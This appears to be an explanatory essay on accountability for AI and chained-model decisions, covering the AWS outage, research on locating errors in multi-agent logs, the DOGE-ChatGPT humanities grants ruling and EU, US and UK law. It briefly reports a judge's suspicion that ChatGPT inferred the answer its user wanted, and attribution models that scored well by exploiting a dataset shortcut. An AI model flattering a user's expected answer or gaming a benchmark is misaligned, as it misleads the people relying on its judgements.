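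The study used exam questions and résumés, and models that are now more than a year old, so its percentages may not apply to drafting regulations, though the general problem probably does. A better checker might be one that works differently from the model it checks, such as an ordinary program that looks up every statute a draft cites and reports any that don't exist. In the boiler case, even a perfectly accurate checker would have passed the rule, because its prompt was to compare the rule with the selection model's finding instead of with the statute.

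### An address record that nobody chose to empty

Engineers have more experience than governments with automatic systems that instruct each other. In October 2025 two such systems, neither of them AI, interfered with each other at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. The failure disrupted many services and, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, crippled the messaging app Signal for hours.

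AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened. DynamoDB is a database that many other services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of particular machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to update by hand, so a program called the DNS Planner writes plans for which machines should receive traffic, and another program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. For safety, three copies of the Enactor run independently.

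Late on October 19, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest. The slow Enactor then overwrote that plan with its old one. At the same time, the faster Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

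The deletion left DynamoDB's main address record for the region empty and prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation couldn't repair the record and people had to step in. They restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Later, an automatic health check began removing working machines, until engineers switched off part of that automation too.

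No engineer decided that the record should be empty, and the check, the clean-up and the spare copies were all sensible precautions. AWS's engineers still identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes, and later worked out the sequence that had emptied the main one. AWS doesn't describe its logs, but they were presumably good, because its account gives the order of events, often to the minute. The Planner and the Enactor had separate, narrow jobs, and one company owned both. They also followed fixed rules, so engineers could in principle reproduce the empty record by recreating the same delays.

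Having an owner also mattered after the diagnosis. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the fault before turning them on again. It also commits to publishing a summary of each major failure and keeping it available for at least five years (AWS lists them on one page). Outsiders can't check most of the company's account of its mistake, but it is a much fuller explanation than people in Idaho got when their care budgets fell.

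A chain of language models would lack some of these advantages. The same prompt can produce different answers, so rerunning the chain may not reproduce the mistake. If the agency rents its models, the supplier may have replaced one since then. The failure may also be much less obvious. Customers noticed at once that they couldn't reach DynamoDB, but the repeal of a boiler test might not hurt anyone until the following winter. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a traditional program, which reports an error where it fails, and an agent, which can fail silently because of a bad decision many steps earlier.

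### Which agent made the mistake?

Researchers have tested how well language models can find the source of a failure in a chain of agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in the Who&When dataset. The systems had tried to answer practical questions, for instance by searching the web. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that people had carefully designed one of the systems, which produced 58 of the failures. An algorithm had built the other 126 systems, choosing the agents' names, prompts and tools for each question, so most of the failures come from machines that another machine configured.

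Zhang and colleagues looked for the "decisive error" in each failure, which is the earliest mistake that would turn the failure into a success if someone corrected it and the later steps changed accordingly. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding these errors, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion.

The language models did much worse. The best method for naming the responsible agent, which gave the model the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for picking at random. The best method for finding the decisive step, which showed the model the log one step at a time, was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% at random. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all the methods found the right step very rarely, if at all.

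Results have improved a lot since then. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) give an example of the kind of mistake they want to catch. One agent correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the rest of the chain carried the mistake into the final answer. Every later step therefore looks wrong too, even though the error came from the misreading.

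The method first has a model estimate which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks whether, in the most likely connections, the agent used the information faithfully, passed on an existing mistake, repaired one or made a new one. Finally, the model rereads the whole log with these findings and picks the decisive step.

| Failures in Who&When | Agent named correctly | Decisive step found |
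|---|---|---|
| System designed by people (58) | 59% | 31% |
| Systems built by an algorithm (126) | 67% | 54% |

This was the best or joint best of eight methods at finding the step when all used the same underlying model. It may not be the best available, since *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the highest accuracy for steps on both groups. Much of the progress seems to come from better models. A simple method from 2025 has a model repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the mistake. It found the decisive step in 7% of the failures from the human-designed system in 2025, and in 31% when Guo and colleagues adapted it to a newer model, matching their own method.

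Scores are often higher on newer datasets in which researchers plant the mistakes. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run. BLADE found the decisive step 81% of the time on one part of it. But a planted mistake can be easy to find without understanding what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in another part of the dataset, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time there, without using the content of that reasoning.

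GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 didn't depend on this clue, and found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of cases. Models trained on the dataset's answers scored almost 100%, but when Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. An agency that buys a diagnostic tool because of its excellent score could be buying one of these models. Guo and colleagues removed data that revealed where errors had been planted, so their 81% isn't necessarily inflated, but the scores on natural failures are a safer guide to how well a tool will work in practice.

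Some of the low scores may also reflect the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and that models find a range of them when researchers ask more than once. In the boiler case, a better prompt would have saved the tests, and so might a summary that passed on the lawyer's argument. Under the 2025 definition, the prompt is to blame because it came first. That convention is convenient for engineers, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the repeal.

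These tools look more useful for auditing a chain than for contesting its decisions. The 2025 methods were often wrong about individual failures of the human-designed system, but each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An agency could use that to decide which agent to improve, but a tenant who wants to know what went wrong with one regulation would get an unreliable answer. The researchers also had complete logs and knew from the start that each run had failed, whereas an agency may not know that a repeal was a mistake until someone is hurt.

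### How common is machine-written code?

Software companies already let models write much of the code that other programs run on. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's agents can also delegate hours of work to other agents.

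Google's chief executive has published similar figures. Fortune (2024) reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) says the share rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% by April 2026, and that engineers approve this code. The two companies may count differently, so the 80% and 75% figures may not be comparable. Both companies sell AI models and have an interest in showing that these models work well. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic published its account while preparing to go public.

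An engineer's approval means less if she has much more code to approve. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer had two hours to check 300 lines, she could spend 24 seconds on each, but with 2,400 lines she could spend only three. The company says human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged. It estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But it presents these bugs as mistakes its engineers had made and missed, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote. Given the research on shared errors, Claude might do worse on its own code.

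None of these figures covers government, and the SweetREX documents don't show how often agencies let one model set another's prompts or thresholds. An agency may also depend on machine-written code without having decided to, because it buys software from companies that use it. A benefits office might know who signed the contract, and its supplier might know who approved the code, without either person having read the line that sets the income limit.

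## Who is answerable when a model, or a chain of models, is wrong?

Suppose a benefits office uses code that none of its staff have read, and one line sets the income limit $200 too low. Hundreds of people lose a payment, and everyone they complain to can truthfully say that the mistake was somebody else's. This looks like an accountability gap, where harm occurs and no one can be made to explain it, answer for it or put it right. Philosophers disagree about whether computers create such gaps or only give people better excuses.

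### Excuses and lost control

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for software failures. So many people work on a large program that each contributes only a little to a failure. People treat bugs as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault. Officials blame the computer, as when a clerk says the system won't let her change a record. Software companies claim ownership of their programs, while their licences disclaim liability for what the programs do. Nissenbaum thought people were still responsible for such failures, and that these barriers helped them avoid answering for what went wrong.

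Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in 2004. He argued that with some machines there may be nobody to hold responsible, even if everyone is honest and careful. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns from experience changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
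3. Therefore, neither of them is responsible when it does harm.
4. Society won't give up such machines, so it faces harms for which nobody is responsible.

The second step fits language models better than it fits the models many agencies use, which stop learning before they are installed. An agency could test such a model on thousands of old cases before installing it, but nobody can foresee a language model's answer to every prompt, even if its weights never change.

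People often blame somebody anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems and noticed that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The Polish clerks who lacked time to check unemployment profiles would be good candidates for this kind of blame.

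### What an injured tenant might want

We can test these ideas on the invented boiler case, in which an agency repealed annual safety tests because of a prompt a model had written. Suppose a faulty boiler poisons a tenant with carbon monoxide the following winter.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that an AI system might undermine. The tenant might want someone to blame and perhaps punish. She might want the person who ended the tests to explain why. As a citizen, she might want an official to justify the repeal to a court or legislature with power over the agency. She might also ask whose job it was to prevent the accident and whether that person knew it.

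She could get some of these without the others. A minister could resign over the accident without being able to say why the tests ended. The agency could publish every prompt and so explain the repeal completely, while every official involved showed that they had followed instructions. People who say that AI does or doesn't create a gap may therefore be talking about different things.

### Choosing a machine nobody can predict

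Several philosophers reply to Matthias that people remain responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does, even though she can't control each shot, because she controls whether it is there. Peter Königs (2022) objects that believers in a responsibility gap haven't clearly explained when it arises or why it would be so bad. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap. Holding someone responsible can mean demanding reasons or changes as well as assigning blame, and he thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

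In the boiler case, these replies give good grounds for blaming the official who approved the chain of models. Suppose she expected about 96 mistakes in every 1,000 regulations. She couldn't have known that the boiler tests would be one of them, but a landlord who never services his 1,000 boilers can't predict which one will fail either, and nobody thinks this excuses him. If she never asked for an error rate, that is little excuse, because she could easily have had one measured.

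But how much blame she deserves depends on how careful she was. If she read the prompt, had lawyers check 200 of the results, and found nothing wrong, Matthias seems right that nobody deserves much blame for the poisoned tenant. The same can happen without computers, when a careful lawyer misreads a statute.

The careful lawyer can tell the tenant how she read the statute and why, but the official who approved the chain of models can explain only why she trusted it. The replies to Matthias therefore close most of the gap in blame but much less of the gap in explanation. They also don't ensure that somebody reads the prompt before the repeal, so an agency has to give a particular person that job and enough time to do it.

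### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A US court has considered a real case with some of these features. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations were unconstitutional.

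President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), along with environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff rated each Biden-era grant's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then used these ratings as a starting point. Neither had previously worked in government or judged the scholarly merit of humanities projects.

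Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate, so he turned to the ones the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and explain in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

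This prompt was a policy rule, and the words "at all" set something like a very low threshold. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to make its new exhibition "inclusive", and for projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany and digitise old Boston Pops broadcasts. Asking whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose would probably have produced a much shorter list. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT also inferred which answer Fox wanted, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

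Fox and Cavanaugh might have corrected some of these mistakes by reading the applications, but they didn't. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the amount of the grant and whether any money was left to cancel. The ratings were also a warning, because staff who knew the agency's work had already judged that these projects had nothing to do with DEI.

The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government flagged as related to DEI and terminated for that reason, using lists that combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers. The government cancelled the other roughly 420 on other grounds, such as being "Biden grants". Since so few grants survived, Fox and Cavanaugh might well have cancelled many of the 1,057 without ChatGPT, in which case its answers served more to justify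 those cancellations than to decide them.

### Whose classifications were they?

The government said that the terminations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It pointed out that the state doesn't have to subsidise every kind of speech. It denied classifying grants by race or other protected characteristics. It also maintained that NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had made the final decision, and McDonald testified to this.

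McMahon understood the government to be arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes the narrower claim that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of a grant and inform the reasons for calling it DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". It is reasonable to distinguish between consulting a program and obeying it.

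But this distinction wouldn't have helped the government much. The classifications were Fox's if he had considered ChatGPT's answers and then made up his own mind, and even if he had simply copied the answers, he was still the one who decided to use them.

McMahon attributes the classifications to the government because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its reasons for terminating grants. She calls ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". She compares the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software, an excuse courts don't accept.

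She also notes that the government couldn't identify a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. As with the Polish clerks, a lack of overrides alone doesn't prove that nobody looked. But in this case the court could read ChatGPT's answers, and many were so strange that anyone checking them would surely have rejected some. Fox also defended several under oath. He agreed that a film about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in 1873, was DEI because it focused on a single race.

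In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, the policy lawyer Jordan Ascher (2026) says the main lesson is that language models are tools and that agencies shouldn't treat them as decision-makers. This reading is sensible, but he overstates ChatGPT's role when he says that its outputs were the basis for terminating all of the 1,400-plus grants.

### The chairman's name on the letters

Congress gave NEH's chair authority over its grants. On 1 April 2025 McDonald wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding, but he added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE's staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom, and sent them from addresses outside the agency. In the letters, they told grantees to contact McDonald with urgent questions.

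McDonald hadn't known that DOGE had used ChatGPT. McMahon concludes that his signature was a "fig leaf" and that DOGE had made the decisions without legal authority. Congress had made McDonald responsible for the grants, but DOGE had almost all the power over them and no legal responsibility for them.

This resembles Elish's crumple zone, except that McDonald had lost control to other people rather than to a machine. He still gets the blame. Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, an Associated Press article on the ruling, that McDonald sent the letters. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says that he cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates.

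The grantees had to fight for an explanation. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, but none mentioned ChatGPT or showed how the grants were chosen. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs alleged that the government had refused to search DOGE's records. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it produced about 3,700 more documents in January, nine months after the terminations. The plaintiffs also accused McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh of failing to preserve official messages on Signal, a messaging app. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after a few days.

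The grantees eventually learned what the rule was, but only because Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers survived in a spreadsheet and a judge insisted on seeing them. If Fox had typed the descriptions into a chat window and deleted the conversation, the grantees might never have found out.

### What the ruling leaves unsettled

The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The appeals court is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The plaintiffs have also appealed over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, and ACLS, the lead plaintiff, said the court would hear that appeal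 on 29 May.

The appeals court could uphold the result without discussing ChatGPT, for example by agreeing only that DOGE had no authority over the grants. McMahon's reasoning about AI might then remain one trial judge's view, which other courts can follow but don't have to.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations but did not order it to pay the grant money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that NEH has begun restoring grants. This comes late for some people, including the historian Benjamin Holtzman, who alleged that he had no other income when DOGE ended his grant because its terms had barred him from teaching while he wrote his book. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official capacities, so the judgment binds their offices and doesn't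 require either of them to pay anything personally.

### When a model writes the prompt

McMahon could point to a person who had chosen ChatGPT, written the question and decided that DEI was the test. In a chain of models there might be no such person. An agency head could ask an AI agent to find grants that don't serve the administration's priorities. The agent might rent a model from another company, write a prompt for it and return a list, which the agency head then signs.

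If the question in the agent's prompt is whether a project relates to DEI, the agency would probably still lose, because the agency head picked the agent, gave it a goal and acted on its list. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, points the same way. It treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. It would be strange if a government could escape responsibility by using one program to choose another.

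A prompt that sounds neutral is harder to challenge in court. Suppose the agent prompts the other model to reject projects with "a narrow audience", and this removes 60% of projects on minority history but only 10% of others. In her ruling, McMahon distinguishes explicit classifications, such as Fox's search for "tribal" and "gay", from policies that merely affect groups differently. When the government classifies people by race, a court doesn't need to know its motive, but people challenging a neutral policy with unequal effects must show that the government had a discriminatory purpose.

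When an official writes such a rule, her emails may show why she chose it. Here the agency head might never have thought about audiences, and the agent's log might contain no reason, or one that doesn't reflect how the agent arrived at the prompt. Nobody lied or hid anything, but the people who lost their grants would struggle to prove a purpose. Ascher points out that evidence as blunt as Fox's exchanges with ChatGPT is extremely rare in constitutional cases. It may become rarer as agencies delegate more of the wording to models.

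No court seems to have decided whether it can infer an agency's purpose from a prompt that a model wrote. In 2024, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judge them by objective standards of conduct. They also say a company or person shouldn't owe less care because a program did the work instead of an employee. Under such a standard, the court could ask whether a careful agency would have noticed that the rule removed 60% of one group and 10% of the other. I think this would make sense for negligence claims, but courts would have to change constitutional law to use it for discrimination.

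It is also unclear whether an official who signs a model's list has exercised the judgement that a statute requires of her. McDonald's signature didn't turn DOGE's decision into his own, because DOGE had overruled him. By contrast, an agency head who freely accepts an agent's list without reading it could have refused. Courts might find that she decided badly, or that she never decided at all. The second finding could invalidate the list even if every entry on it were reasonable.

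### The agency, the vendor or the person who signed

It is simplest for the person affected if the institution using the chain is answerable for all of it. She knows which agency stopped her payment, but she may not know which companies supplied the models. A court can also order the agency to reconsider its decision without finding out which model was wrong. In the boiler case, the court could strike down the repeal because the agency had failed to consider the tenants' safety.

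A vendor can sometimes prevent harm more easily than its customers can. If 50 agencies rent a model that misreads tables of income, the vendor can fix the fault once, while the agencies would have to discover it 50 times. But holding the vendor responsible makes little sense when the model did what the customer asked. OpenAI wasn't a defendant in the grants case, and it is hard to see what it should have done differently, other than making ChatGPT refuse questions about whether a museum's exhibition relates to DEI.

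Some courts will consider claims against vendors. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, on the theory that its screening software had made the company an agent of the employers who used it. The decision only allowed the lawsuit to continue, and it concerned hiring, where anti-discrimination statutes cover employers' agents. It therefore offers little guidance on whether a company that supplies a model to a benefits office could be liable.

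Responsibility is harder to assign when one company's agent sets up another company's model. Say an agent from company A writes the prompt with the wrong income limit, and company B's model applies it perfectly to 10,000 claims. B's model then wrongly refuses claims because of a mistake A's agent made. Under the law on human agents, someone authorised to appoint a subagent generally answers to the client for what the subagent does. By analogy, A would answer to the agency for the models its agent brought in, and the agency would answer to the claimants. They would then need to sue only the agency, which could try to recover its losses from A.

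The rule doesn't automatically apply to software, because programs aren't legal agents. No court appears to have decided how to divide such losses between companies, so the division will depend largely on their contracts. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who applies the law and economics of agency to AI agents, doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring and incentives, will work well on systems that act so quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

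An agency could also name one official to authorise the whole chain, including its goal, the tools it may use and the prompts it may write for other models. This would do the most for explanation and prevention, because a legislator would know whom to question and the official would know that checking the prompt was her job. But if she lacks the time or power to refuse, she becomes a more senior crumple zone. McDonald had the title and the statutory authority, yet he could not save any of the projects he objected to cancelling.

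### Paying without proving fault

Strict liability means that someone who causes a certain kind of harm must pay for it even if she was careful. Many countries apply it to defective products, and Nissenbaum recommended it for some software in 1996. Victims would not have to show which person or model was at fault, so they could receive compensation even where Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

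Strict liability could also change how careful an agency is. Take the benefits model that wrongly refuses 300 people a year, and assume each loses $2,000. If they have to prove that the agency was careless, each might need an expert who charges $10,000, so hardly anyone will sue and the agency will pay almost nothing. Under strict liability, a claimant only has to show that she was entitled to the money. If all 300 claim, the agency owes $600,000 a year. It would then be worth spending $200,000 on a check that catches half the mistakes, because this would save $300,000.

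In the United States, Congress would have to change the law to make the federal government strictly liable, because the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the statute that lets people sue it for negligence doesn't allow strict liability. The same statute bars damages for officials' policy choices, so the poisoned tenant probably couldn't get damages from the agency for repealing the boiler tests even if human lawyers had written every word. Part of the accountability gap for policy rules, as opposed to single decisions, existed before AI.

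A 2024 European Union directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. It wouldn't help someone who had lost only a benefit payment or a grant.

Strict liability also works only if people find out that the model was wrong about them. If a quarter of the 300 realise this and claim, the office owes $150,000 a year, and the $200,000 check would save it only $75,000. A manager watching her budget would then leave the model as it is.

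## Do laws and safeguards restore the ability to question?

People can claim compensation for a model's mistake only if they find out about it. Several governments have therefore given people a right to learn how a computer reached a decision about them, and to object to it. These rights usually cover one decision about one person. If a benefits office raises its cut-off from 60 to 65, an applicant with 63 points may be entitled to know how the office calculated her score. She rarely has a right to ask why the office raised the cut-off, even though she would have qualified under the old one.

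### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

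In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an agency to avoid all this by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. Those customers generally couldn't have explained the score either, because SCHUFA hadn't given them the details.

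The Court held that producing the score is itself a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The ruling therefore depends on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

By the same reasoning, the Polish unemployment profiles would probably have counted as decisions, since clerks overrode fewer than 1 in 100. But anyone making this argument needs to know the override rate, and the agency holds the records. The Court also didn't say how often officials have to depart from a score before it no longer counts as the decision. An agency could try to escape Article 22 by having its staff override more often, even if they did so at random and made the results worse.

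There is some evidence that courts will not accept a token review as real human involvement. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed the automated fraud findings that led to several drivers losing their accounts, but in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found the human involvement little more than symbolic. A ruling can take years, however. OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023. By then SCHUFA said it had already erased the score.

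Public agencies mostly rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises, which can include detecting fraud and tax evasion. The Court held that such a law must still let people get human intervention and challenge the decision. This protects someone the tax office wrongly flagged, but it gives her no say in which patterns the office treats as suspicious.

### What an explanation has to contain

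An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. She had to go to another court to enforce that ruling, which asked the CJEU what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It might, for instance, tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Giving them the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court,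 which then decides how much the person may see. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must also explain any difference between the result it gave the person and the one it reached.

This standard would have helped the man in the invented Idaho example, who couldn't tell whether a typing error or a new formula had cut his care budget. An explanation of how the state had used his data would have shown him which it was. But if the formula had changed, he couldn't have used this right to make the state justify the new one.

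The right also costs a lot to enforce, and few people would go to court twice over a phone contract. Nobody seems to have measured how many people get an explanation that helps them find a mistake.

People in Europe have occasionally used human rights law instead to stop a whole system. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court found the legislation too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. Civil society groups brought the case and didn't have to show that SyRI was wrong about anyone in particular.

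### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has broader rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help public authorities decide who gets benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override an output or stop the system. Experiments on human reviewers give little reason to think that being aware of the bias and able to stop the system is enough. Article 86 lets a person ask whoever used the system to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when an official made the decision herself and used the system's output only as advice.

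However, the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging or Idaho's spreadsheet. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree on a new timeline in April 2026 but settled on one in May, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as employment and public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 is among the postponed duties. The Article 26(11) duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them has also been postponed to a new fixed date, according to Digital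 Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed postponing the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so an applicant could argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, as originally planned. An agency could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

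Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed restructuring it as part of a package to simplify digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, welcomed signs that the Council had dropped this idea. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would mainly help banks and phone companies, because a benefits office relies on a statute, not a contract with the applicant.

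A draft report in Parliament also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its full negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, and the Council and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they finish, Article 22 applies in its original form.

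### Rules that courts can set aside

The main American safeguard, by contrast, is stronger against general rules than against a single score. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal courts set aside agency actions, including new regulations and repeals, that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case began in 1981, when the US road safety agency repealed a rule that cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to use belts that people could easily detach, so the agency thought the rule might save few lives. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. In the invented boiler case, a tenants' lawyer could similarly argue, without needing to know which model wrote the repeal, that the agency never considered replacing annual tests with a test every two years.

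Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when adopting it, so an agency can't have a model write better ones after someone sues. It can still have a model write persuasive reasons beforehand. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived". The challengers had internal emails and testimony, which are hard to get when an agency doesn't disclose that a model did the drafting.

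This safeguard has often worked. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University found that the first Trump administration lost or backed down in more than three-quarters of the lawsuits over its deregulation and other agency policies. That share probably overstates a typical person's chances, because state governments and well-funded groups brought many of the cases and could choose weak rules to challenge.

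Requirements to notify the public are weaker against rules that agencies treat as internal, such as the settings of a fraud model. In Arkansas, though, a state judge in 2018 blocked an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The claimants didn't have to prove that the algorithm had miscalculated anyone's hours. But a state that loses for this reason can adopt much the same algorithm again after giving proper notice.

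The White House budget office added some protection for individuals in an April 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI. The memo applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements.

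This clearly covers a model that denies benefits. An agency could argue that it doesn't cover a model that drafts regulations, because a draft has no effect until an official adopts it. The memo is also an instruction from one part of the government to another, so someone who loses a benefit generally can't sue the agency for ignoring it. Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but HUD's inventory didn't include SweetREX.

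### Britain and the reliable computer

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but it has since relaxed the ones on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell those people and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards by having a clerk approve everything.

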